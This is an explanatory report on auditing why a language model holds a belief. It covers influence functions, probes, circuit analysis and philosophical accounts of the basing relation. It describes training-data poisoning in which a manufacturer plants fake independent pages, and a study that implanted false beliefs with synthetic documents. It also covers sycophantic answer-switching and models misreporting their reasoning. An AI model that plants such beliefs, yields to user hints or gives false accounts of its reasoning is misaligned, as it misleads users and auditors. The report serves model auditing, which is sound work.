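# Explaining why a language model holds a belief, not only what the belief is

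## What a model believes and why it believes it

Researchers have workable ways of finding out what a language model treats as true, but finding out why is harder. Two families of methods address this question. Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to an output. Its best-known form is influence functions, which estimate that contribution from gradients. Circuit analysis traces the computation inside the model that produced a particular answer. Much of the practical interest comes from auditing, because someone can plant a claim in a model's training data or press for it in conversation, and the resulting answer may be word for word the same as one based on good evidence.

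Three hypothetical models all answer that a certain pesticide is safe for farm workers who follow the label. The trial model learned this from reports of toxicology trials. The marketing model learned it from web pages that the manufacturer wrote to look like independent advice and planted where AI companies collect training text. The hint model has no settled view and gave this answer because the user had opened with "I've sprayed this for years and I'm sure it's harmless."

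A check of content compares a model's assertions with the facts. It can't distinguish these three models, because all pass if the pesticide is safe and all fail if it is dangerous. Rephrasing the question does not distinguish the trial model from the marketing model, since both have learned the claim thoroughly. The hint model may change its answer if the auditor starts a new conversation without the hint, but that tests the cause of the belief rather than its content.

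The cause of a belief also affects what the auditor does next. The trial model needs no repair, except perhaps a check on whether newer trials agree. With the marketing model, the auditor would look for other claims the manufacturer planted, because the same pages would have produced the same answer even if the pesticide were poisonous. The hint model's training documents on pesticides may be fine. The problem is that the model will also agree with the next user, who suspects the pesticide causes headaches.

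Something similar to the marketing model's situation has happened with a real herbicide. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review that found no health risk to humans from Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate. Emails released in a lawsuit in 2017 indicated that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had ghostwritten the review. The journal retracted it in November 2025, when it had 614 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the researchers who had requested the retraction, describe in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) how the review also reached Wikipedia's articles on the herbicide. Many AI models are trained on Wikipedia, but Kaurov and Oreskes did not measure any effect on a model's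 answers.

The retraction did not settle whether glyphosate is safe. The notice mostly concerned the review's hidden authorship and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, told Retraction Watch that regulators worldwide have independently found glyphosate safe when used as directed. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as probably carcinogenic. So a model could conceivably hold a true belief about glyphosate based on a paper that its journal has retracted.

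### What a belief is in a network of numbers

In this report, a model believes a proposition if it is stably disposed to treat it as true across wordings and tasks. The proposition is the content of the belief. This definition does not depend on whether the model is conscious. It follows the dispositionalist tradition in philosophy, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) presents in Robert Stalnaker's version: a person believes something if they are inclined to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. Readers who object to using the word for a machine can use "quasi-belief", the philosopher David Chalmers's term in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. By this definition, the hint model asserts that the pesticide is safe but does not believe it.

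A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that fix how it turns input text into output text. During training the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss turns that prediction into a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If a document continues "the pesticide is safe" and the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that token is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.6 it would be about 0.5. The gradient of the loss states, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step the other way:

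$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the loss on the text processed at that step, and $\eta$ for the step size. Real training recipes refine the rule, but the principle survives. Over $T$ steps the changes pile up in the same weights, and only their total remains:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)$$

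The finished model's weights, $\theta_T$, do not record which document contributed which part. A trial report and a planted page that both call the pesticide safe can push the weights in similar directions. Researchers therefore have to estimate a belief's origin, meaning the training events that caused it to form.

When a user types a question, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new lists, called activations, for the next layer. The activations depend on the prompt, but the weights stay the same across conversations.

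*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies to neural networks a distinction from the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. A dispositional belief is inactive but ready for use, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent belief, which Chalmers prefers to call a judgment, is active at the time. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

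A judgment can differ from the dispositions behind it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses people who sincerely profess that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. The hint model is a cruder case. Its judgment that the pesticide is safe exists only in the activations of one conversation, and it comes from a general readiness, stored in the weights, to agree with users. An auditor who searched the training data for documents about pesticides would therefore miss the source of the judgment.

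### Reading the content

The easiest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it repeatedly in different words. A single answer can mislead because it may be an accident of wording, which consistent answers rule out. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

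In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F. Their tests went well beyond rewording the question. They had the model write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget and defend the 450°F figure over four turns against a second model that disputed it. Most of the planted beliefs held up, even when the prompt warned that the model had just been trained on something false. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up much less well. Behavioural checks can establish that a belief is deep, but a deep belief can still come from documents that somebody made up.

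A probe reads activations instead of answers. Researchers take statements whose truth they already know, run them through the model and save the activations $h$ at some layer. They then fit a small classifier, often of the form

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, it is presumably picking up how the model represents truth. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a probe with three outputs, true, false and neither, which they interpret as belief, disbelief and suspension of belief. The third output is useful, since a two-way probe has to force a verdict even where the model has no view.

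Probes can miss planted falsehoods, including the kind the pesticide auditor needs to detect. When Slocum and colleagues applied an ordinary truth probe to their planted claims, it classed most of them as true and the facts they had displaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to tell planted falsehoods from genuine facts. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training cutoff and three of five about plausible earlier events. A manufacturer's false claim that its product is safe is more like the claims this probe missed than like the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

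Probes fail on the hint model in another way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions, first with no context and then with a user biography that claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements separated these switched answers from honest ones with an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer and a random switched answer in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all their kinds of data, including switched answers, did well. The information is therefore in the activations, but an auditor who has not collected examples of hinting is likely to miss it.

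The choice of layer matters even for plain facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 classified such statements almost perfectly but got negated ones backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

A probe that identifies the content of a belief correctly may still be reading a state that the model doesn't use. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use, meaning that the model's behaviour draws on the state. Use is harder to meet than the others. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along the most general truth direction they had identified made the model's answers slightly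 worse, and they suggest that the direction may play no causal part in truthful output.

### Four questions inside one "why"

"Why does it believe that?" can ask for four different things:

1. What training caused the belief?
2. What other beliefs support it?
3. What computation produced this answer?
4. What reason does the model give?

Existing methods cover these questions unevenly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, training examples or internal components. Attribution to training examples answers the question about training. Attribution to components and attribution to parts of the input both help explain the computation, and an auditor would find the hint in the input. The scheme has no separate category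 for support from other beliefs.

Dies and colleagues come closer to measuring how well a belief is supported. A model might believe "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. They score the stability of a belief $P$ as the share of other propositions $x$, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which the probability of $P$ given $x$ stays above a threshold. They estimate that probability by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P." Across 12 models, belief strength alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in this score. They also paired beliefs of equal strength and challenged both in conversation. The less stable belief changed more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area, though most of the individual estimates were too noisy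 to rule out no difference.

The score measures how well a belief fits with related beliefs, but does not identify which of them it depends on. A good fit also doesn't rule out that the belief was planted. The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues, for example, included background facts and corroborating arguments to support each planted claim.

The reason a model gives is the easiest of the four to obtain and the least dependable. All three pesticide models could write that toxicology trials found no harm, but the sentence would correctly explain only the trial model's answer. Fierro and colleagues list training data attribution, written reasoning and citations as possible justifications for a model's belief, and say it is still unsettled which are valid. This may be hard to settle partly because they are answers to different questions. Attribution traces where the belief came from,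 while a citation is something the model produces on request.

### Logging thoughts, reasons and mechanisms

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, which would record a system's propositional attitudes over time, such as its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, with the content of each. In his chess example, the log shows the goal of winning, then a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. A full log is impossible because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical log would record only active judgments or the attitudes that matter most.

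The entry for all three pesticide models could be the same judgment, held with confidence 0.9, that the pesticide is safe. Chalmers suggests two extensions to the log. Reason logging would show the system's reasons for an attitude, possibly as links from earlier attitudes that helped form it. Mechanism logging would show the internal mechanisms responsible. A good reason log should reveal that the hint model relied on the user's opinion, because it would link "the user thinks it is harmless" to "it is safe". It might not reveal the problem with the marketing model, whose link from "independent advisers found no harm" to "it is safe" could look as sound as the trial model's. The auditor has to check the training data to learn who wrote those advisers' pages.

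Although a model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, Chalmers rejects it as a reason log in its current form, because models often misreport what influenced them and leave out a great deal. In early 2025 he knew of no broad and reliable technique even for plain thought logging, and he treated its two extensions as ideals to keep in mind. Reason logging also requires an account of what makes one attitude a reason for another, which engineering alone will not supply. Chalmers proposes logging a link when the earlier attitude "plays a substantial role in the formation" of the later one. Philosophers discuss what kind of role would make it a reason under the name "the basing relation".

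## What would count as a model's grounds

A person can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for a different reason. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is innocent. One believes it because of the evidence. The other stays undecided until his horoscope tells him to see the best in people. Only the first juror's belief rests on the evidence. The basing relation is philosophers' term for the link between a belief and the reasons it rests on. Most of them think that having good reasons doesn't justify a belief unless the belief rests on them.

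A language model can be in the second juror's position. Its training data may include every toxicology trial of a pesticide, yet its belief that the pesticide is safe may rest on pages the manufacturer planted. An auditor who finds the trials in the training data has shown only that good evidence was available.

Some causes of a belief are not reasons for it, even bad ones. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the literature on basing, contrasts Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because of a message in a fortune cookie, with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The message is a poor reason, but it is Bobby's reason, so the survey calls it operative. The lesion is merely explanatory because it causes Jessie's beliefs without giving her a reason for them. Similarly, if a corrupted file altered a model's weights and left it convinced that the pesticide is safe,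 the corruption would explain the belief, but the belief would have no ground.

### Four accounts and the tests they imply

Most accounts of basing are causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Paul Moser's version, in which a belief is based on a reason if the reason is a sustaining cause, meaning that it keeps the belief in place. Moser adds that the believer must at some point have been aware that the reason supports the belief. To apply the causal part to a model, an auditor would suppress whatever internal state represents "the trials found no harm" and check whether the model still treated the pesticide as safe. The awareness condition is much harder to check in a network.

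On Marshall Swain's counterfactual account, a reason counts as a ground for a belief if it causes the belief, or if it would have caused the belief had the actual causes been missing. To find the second kind of reason, an auditor would remove the actual causes and check whether something else caused the belief.

Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's account with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, knowing that each can be worked out from the other. Without the measurement, her belief about the period could have supported her belief about the length, so Swain's account seems to make the period a ground for the length, when in fact she inferred the period from the length. The same problem could arise with a model. Suppose it infers from the pesticide's safety that regulators must have approved it, and also accepts that approved pesticides are safe.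 If an auditor suppressed the original support for the safety belief, the model might infer safety from approval instead, and the approval would then look like a ground for the original belief.

Tolliver's account is doxastic, meaning that it depends on what the believer thinks about the reason. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer takes the reason to be evidence for it, so the obvious test is to ask the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where this account gives an odd result. A cult member, Ezekiel, accepts on his leader's word that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and the account implies that even his beliefs about the weather now rest on his belief in God. The account also leaves out young children, who seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

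McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, offers the account closest to what researchers do with neural networks. It defines causes by interventions, which are changes to one variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. A belief rests on a set of reasons $R$ at a given time if three conditions hold:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief. With all the other variables held fixed at some setting, changing the reason can change the belief.
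2. Each reason is an actual cause. Changing it from the value it really has would change the belief, with causes on other routes held at settings that make no difference while the reason stays in place.
3. The reasons are enough together. The belief survives if every other direct cause is switched off.

If $B = 1$ means that the belief is present and $Z$ stands for all direct causes outside $R$, the last condition is

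$$B(R = r_{\text{actual}},\; Z = 0) = 1$$

McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with an attempted arson in which the incendiary device malfunctions, but a short circuit makes a spark that starts a fire anyway. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it works only through the spark. The device could have started the fire without the spark but did not, so it is a direct cause but not an actual one.

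An auditor could run this test on a model that has information about the trials, in a conversation where the user insists that the pesticide is harmless. The auditor would first switch off the influence of the user's remark, leaving the trial evidence alone, to see whether the evidence is enough to produce the belief. Switching off the evidence as well would then show whether it contributed.

### Causes that are not reasons

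Causal accounts have trouble with deviant causal chains, in which something causes a belief in the wrong way to count as its grounds. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but isn't evidence for it.

Something similar could happen in a model. Suppose a user asks about a pesticide sold only in Quebec, and the model's belief about where it is sold makes it answer in French. If the French text in its training data was more favorable to pesticides than the English text, the model might call the product safe in French but be more cautious in English. Being sold in Quebec is not a reason to think a pesticide is safe, yet suppressing the belief about Quebec would change the answer. An attribution graph, a diagram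 of which internal features contributed to which others and to the answer, could also show a path from "Quebec" to "safe".

McCain answers that only direct causes can be grounds. Seeing Sylvia makes no further difference to the belief about pain if we hold the scalded leg fixed. Likewise, the belief about Quebec should make no further difference to the belief about safety if we hold the language fixed.

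Under McCain's conditions, a belief rests only on its direct causes. Suppose Sally infers q from p, and then t from q. Her belief in p is not a direct cause of her belief in t, so t does not rest on p. McCain accepts this consequence but says that t still depends on p, because t rests on q, which rests on p.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out a related problem for interpretability researchers. When A depends on B and B depends on C, A often does not depend on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller argues that we should expect such cases in neural networks, where information usually has many routes from one component to another.

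Mueller also shows that looking only at effects on the final answer can hide the steps before it. Earlier researchers had mapped how Pythia 70M, a small open model, continues numbered lists. Their map showed nothing leading into a feature for "the next item in a sequence", because they had kept only components that affected the output. Mueller looked instead for components that affected that feature, and found a chain leading to it from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. An auditor who wants to know what produced an intermediate step may have to trace that step separately.

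Requiring grounds to be direct causes of a belief may even rule out evidence altogether. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, argues that evidence works by making a proposition seem true to the believer. Once that seeming is held fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief, so evidence is never a direct cause. Similarly, holding the activations of a network's last layer fixed removes the effect of everything earlier.

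The best defence is that directness depends on which variables are included. McCain's list consists mainly of mental states such as beliefs and perceptions. The equivalent for a model would be features that represent propositions, rather than every number in every layer. That seems right, but the auditor has to choose which features to include, and two auditors with different lists could find different grounds for the same belief.

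*Epistemic Reasons II* handles deviant chains by adding a requirement about what the believer treats as a reason. A belief rests on a reason if the believer treats considerations like it as reasons for conclusions like that belief, and the reason leads to the belief because the believer treats them this way. A believer can do this without having the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey.

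For a model, this suggests looking for a pattern across cases. If a model thinks one pesticide is safe because of trial results, bad results should lead it to think another is dangerous. The same approach could help explain why a model goes along with a user's hint. If it treats the user's experience as evidence, a farmer who has sprayed crops for forty years should sway it more than someone who has never seen a farm. If both sway it equally, the hint is probably not working as evidence, and looks more like Jessie's lesion than Bobby's fortune cookie.

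### When there is more than one candidate

Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer believes that the client is innocent of the eighth because the tarot cards say so. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and recognises that it does. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to blame one person for all eight, so he keeps the belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer nevertheless knows that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and knows it because of the argument. If Lehrer is right, a reason can ground a belief without causing it.

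Swain and Tolliver both designed their accounts to agree with Lehrer. Many others, including Alvin Goldman, don't share Lehrer's intuition about the example. *Epistemic Reasons II* notes that the example works only if the argument makes no difference to the lawyer's belief, and that it is then hardly clear that he knows anything.

Safety training might make a language model reluctant to call any pesticide safe. The model calls a product safe only when the user does so first, but if asked why, it accurately summarizes trials showing that the product is safe. On a doxastic account, the trials could be the model's ground, while on a causal account the ground, if it has one, is the user's remark. The causal account is more useful to an auditor, who can use it to predict how the model will answer a user who says the opposite. The summary of the trials could still help the user decide whether the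 answer is right.

In Lehrer's example, the good reason plays no part in causing the belief. In overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on the corner legs alone or on the middle leg alone.

Suppose that either the trial reports or the planted pages would have been enough to make a model believe the pesticide safe. Write $B(T, M)$ for whether the belief forms, with $T$ and $M$ equal to 1 if the training data include the trials and the marketing pages. Then

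$$B(1,1) = B(1,0) = B(0,1) = 1, \qquad B(0,0) = 0$$

Removing only the trials or only the marketing pages changes nothing, so an auditor who tried each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Mueller warns that interventions on a network's components miss causes in the same way. Testing combinations would catch these causes, but 20 groups of documents have more than a million combinations.

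McCain's conditions deal with this by testing a reason with the competing influences removed. In one case, Sally has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. McCain concludes that the belief is based on her reasons, and adds that most people's beliefs would be in doubt if a suspect influence were enough to disqualify them. By the same reasoning, planted pages in a training set do not by themselves make a belief badly grounded. The pages would matter if the trials turned out to be fraudulent, because the model would still believe what the trials had claimed.

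The conditions can still miss a bias in how a believer weighs evidence. Flowerree imagines Chet, an employer who reads Trayvon's job application and correctly judges it weak. Chet would have judged the same application differently if the name on it had sounded white. Race is not one of his premises, so a search for bad reasons would find nothing. Likewise, a model might judge one company's trials fairly by luck but dismiss identical trials from a competitor. An auditor would have to swap the company names to detect the bias.

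### Forgotten evidence

Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. Moore retells Goldman's example of Sally, who reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the *New York Times* and two years later remembers the conclusion but not the source. Language models are probably in this position most of the time. A model may retain the conclusion of a toxicology trial but be unable to report who ran it, how many people took part or what the researchers measured.

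On one view, forgotten evidence is still the ground for a belief. People seem justified in believing that tigers come from Asia even after forgetting how they learned it, and the best explanation may be that they once had a good reason. If so, the origin of a model's belief can also be its present ground, and a method that identified the training documents the belief came from would also identify its ground.

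The opposing view is that a belief can't rest on a reason the believer no longer has. Keith Korcz's account, which combines causal and doxastic conditions, explicitly rules out such a basis. The tiger belief might instead rest on something like "I feel sure of this, and such feelings have usually been right." *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the idea that a belief's ground is whatever originally caused it, because people can lose old grounds and gain new ones. McCain's account likewise describes what a belief is based on at a particular time, so a belief that began as a guess can later rest on good evidence. On this view, tracing a model's belief to its training documents reveals the belief's history, but its present ground could be something else, or it might have none.

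The comparison with people may also be too generous to models. Sally presumably read the article, understood the evidence and accepted the conclusion because of it. A model trained on the same article learns to predict all of its words, and it could learn to assert the conclusion without ever using the evidence. Even someone who thinks forgotten evidence remains a ground would need some sign that the model once used it as evidence.

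Moore mentions accounts on which a belief rests on a reason if the believer would revise the belief when the reason changed. An auditor could test this by telling the model that a particular trial was fraudulent and checking whether it became less confident that the pesticide is safe. If it did, the trial would probably still be supporting the belief, though the model might only be reacting to the word "fraudulent". To help rule that out, the auditor could check whether a similar warning about an irrelevant trial had the same effect.

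The view that forgotten evidence stops being a belief's ground suits auditing better, because it separates the belief's origin from its present ground. An auditor can use the origin to judge whether the process that produced the belief was sensitive to the truth, and the present ground to predict what would change the belief.

### What each method can test

Training data attribution tests where a model's belief came from. An influence function, for example, estimates how an answer would have changed if a document had counted for less in training. This is a counterfactual test, but it concerns the model's past, whereas Swain's and McCain's counterfactuals concern the believer's present state.

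Circuit analysis and interventions on activations test what currently causes a model's answer, so they suit causal accounts. But they may not reveal anything that resembles evidence. If a model simply recalls "safe" when given the pesticide's name, a complete circuit for the answer would run from the name to the stored association without including the trials.

Asking a model for its reasons tests a doxastic account, because the answer shows what the model takes its reasons to be, or at least what it presents as its reasons. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives cause to distrust such reports, even when they concern only the model's confidence. Models learn to imitate human language through mechanisms unlike those behind human speech, so they may report what people would report whether or not anything similar lies behind it.

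Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models lack a proper basing relation between what they explain and what they do. In experiments on compiler optimization, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In experiments on tuning the settings of a machine learning system, the gap was 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were equally coherent in both. These results suggest that a coherent explanation is weak evidence of what an answer is based on. However, the experiments covered only two technical tasks, and a mismatch between explaining and acting does not show that a model's beliefs have no grounds.

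The methods can therefore give different explanations of the same belief without any of them being wrong. For a model trained on planted pages, data attribution might trace the belief to the manufacturer, circuit analysis might show simple recall, and the model's own account might cite toxicology trials. Chalmers has proposed reason logging, which would record the attitudes that helped form a belief, but it would need to specify which of these kinds of explanation it was recording.

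### Objections to looking for grounds at all

A model can have grounds for a belief only if it has beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, partly because it does not inhabit the world its human users share.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. The function of such a model's internal states is to fit the text, so a false representation of the world is not defective if it fits the text better.

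Hofweber and colleagues add that this argument does not cover all models. A model's internal states can gain the further function of being true through training that rewards truthful answers, a camera that connects the model to the world, or training text that developers chose for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true.

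Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid this dispute by studying "generalized propositional attitudes", which they can do without deciding whether the system has a mind. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it has something like a representation of the temperature and a goal. This is enough for an audit, because the auditor can still ask what an attitude depends on. To have grounds, though, a model needs more than a thermostat has. Something in the model must represent the evidence and affect the conclusion because of what it represents.

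Moore argues that a belief can't be based on a brain process. Reasons stand in logical relations to beliefs, but firing neurons as such do not. People can usually become aware of their reasons and revise them by thinking, but they can't introspect their neurons or adjust the flow of ions. Moore also argues that a belief caused by a tumour or a neuroscientist's implant is badly based because its cause is not a justifying reason, and that an ordinary brain process isn't one either. If this applies to neural networks, a circuit can't be a model's reason.

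Moore also supplies most of the reply, which is that a reason can be realized in a brain process, and then the belief rests on the reason. McCain makes a similar point with a case in which Sally's reasons cause her belief through a very strange neural pathway, but the belief still rests on those reasons.

"The model's representation that the trials found no harm leads it to represent the pesticide as safe" might describe a ground. "This component adds this vector at layer 20" does not, though both descriptions could be true of the same circuit. The auditor would have to show that the first description is accurate, for instance by changing the represented result from "no harm" to "nerve damage" and checking that the conclusion changes to match.

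Moore's points about awareness and revision are harder to answer. A model may have no way to report what a circuit represents or to revise it by thinking. But Moore's argument is about reasons that consist of other beliefs, and it doesn't rule out other ways that beliefs could be properly based.

### What follows from a bad ground

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the belief. Suppose someone believes a wall is red because it looks red. A reliable witness's statement that the wall is white would rebut the belief. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall would undercut the belief without showing that it is false, because the wall would look red whether or not it was red.

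Finding that a model's belief rests on planted pages is an undercutting defeater. A new trial showing nerve damage in farm workers would be a rebutting one. Concluding that the pesticide is dangerous because the manufacturer planted the pages would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Likewise, ghostwriting undercuts the retracted glyphosate review as evidence of safety without showing that glyphosate causes cancer.

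Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let $S$ mean that the pesticide is safe and $A$ that the model says so. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(\neg S \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

Suppose an auditor starts out 60% confident that the pesticide is safe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model is nine times as likely to say "safe" when the pesticide is safe as when it isn't, its answer raises the odds to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. The auditor then learns that the answer rests entirely on pages that would have led the model to say "safe" whether or not the pesticide was. That lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, so the auditor's confidence returns to 60%.

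An origin can be evidence against a claim. If manufacturers planted such pages twice as often for dangerous products as for safe ones, the ratio would be one half and the auditor's confidence would fall to about 43%. This argument is legitimate, but it needs evidence about how manufacturers behave.

An undercut belief can also leave the beliefs inferred from it without support. Flowerree describes Ann, who is struck by lightning and comes to believe, for no good reason, that there is a lottery ticket at her feet and that if there is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She validly infers that the lottery is rigged, but this conclusion is no better supported than the beliefs she started with. A model would be in the same position if it inferred that farm workers don't need gloves from a planted safety claim.

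Telling the model about the problem may not help. McCain imagines a duplicate of Sally whose beliefs have no causal connections to one another, so evidence that one belief does not support another could not make her give up the second. If a model has kept the manufacturer's conclusion but no link to the pages it came from, telling it that the pages were fake may not change the belief. The auditor would then have to retrain the model on the belief itself, and check separately whether it still believed that the workers could do without gloves.

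## How influence functions link a prediction to training examples

The most direct way to find out whether a document helped cause a belief is to retrain the model without that document. If the retrained model no longer generates the claim that the pesticide is safe, the document helped cause the belief. Researchers call this the leave-one-out counterfactual. Testing all $n$ documents in a training set would take $n$ more training runs, and one run of a large model can cost millions of dollars. Influence functions use the original trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document, without retraining.

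Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

### Deriving the formula

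Let $z$ be the document and $q$ the query, which is a question together with the answer the auditor wants to explain, such as "safe". The query loss $\mathcal{L}(q, \theta)$ is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. Training on everything gives the weights $\theta^*$, and training without $z$ gives $\theta^*_{-z}$. The leave-one-out effect is the difference in query loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(q, \theta^*_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(q, \theta^*)$$

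If this is positive, removing the document makes the answer less likely, so the document supported it.

Influence functions treat removal as the end of a gradual change. Call the average loss over all $n$ documents, which training minimizes, $J(\theta)$. Add the document's own loss to it, multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

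At $\varepsilon = 0$ nothing has changed. At $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. The derivation finds how fast the best weights move as $\varepsilon$ leaves zero, and then assumes that they keep moving at that rate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

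$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

2. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

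3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

4. Multiplying by the query gradient turns this into a change in the query loss, and multiplying by $-1/n$ turns it into the effect of removal:

$$\mathcal{L}(q, \theta^*_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(q, \theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

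The last factor, the training gradient, describes how further training on the document would change the weights. A document the model already predicts perfectly would cause almost no change. Koh and Liang point out that outliers, which the model predicts badly, can have far more influence than typical examples.

The query gradient describes which changes in the weights would alter the answer. A document scores zero if training on it changes only weights that don't affect the answer about the pesticide. To explain a belief rather than a single answer, an auditor can average the query gradients over many wordings of the question, because the formula is linear in them.

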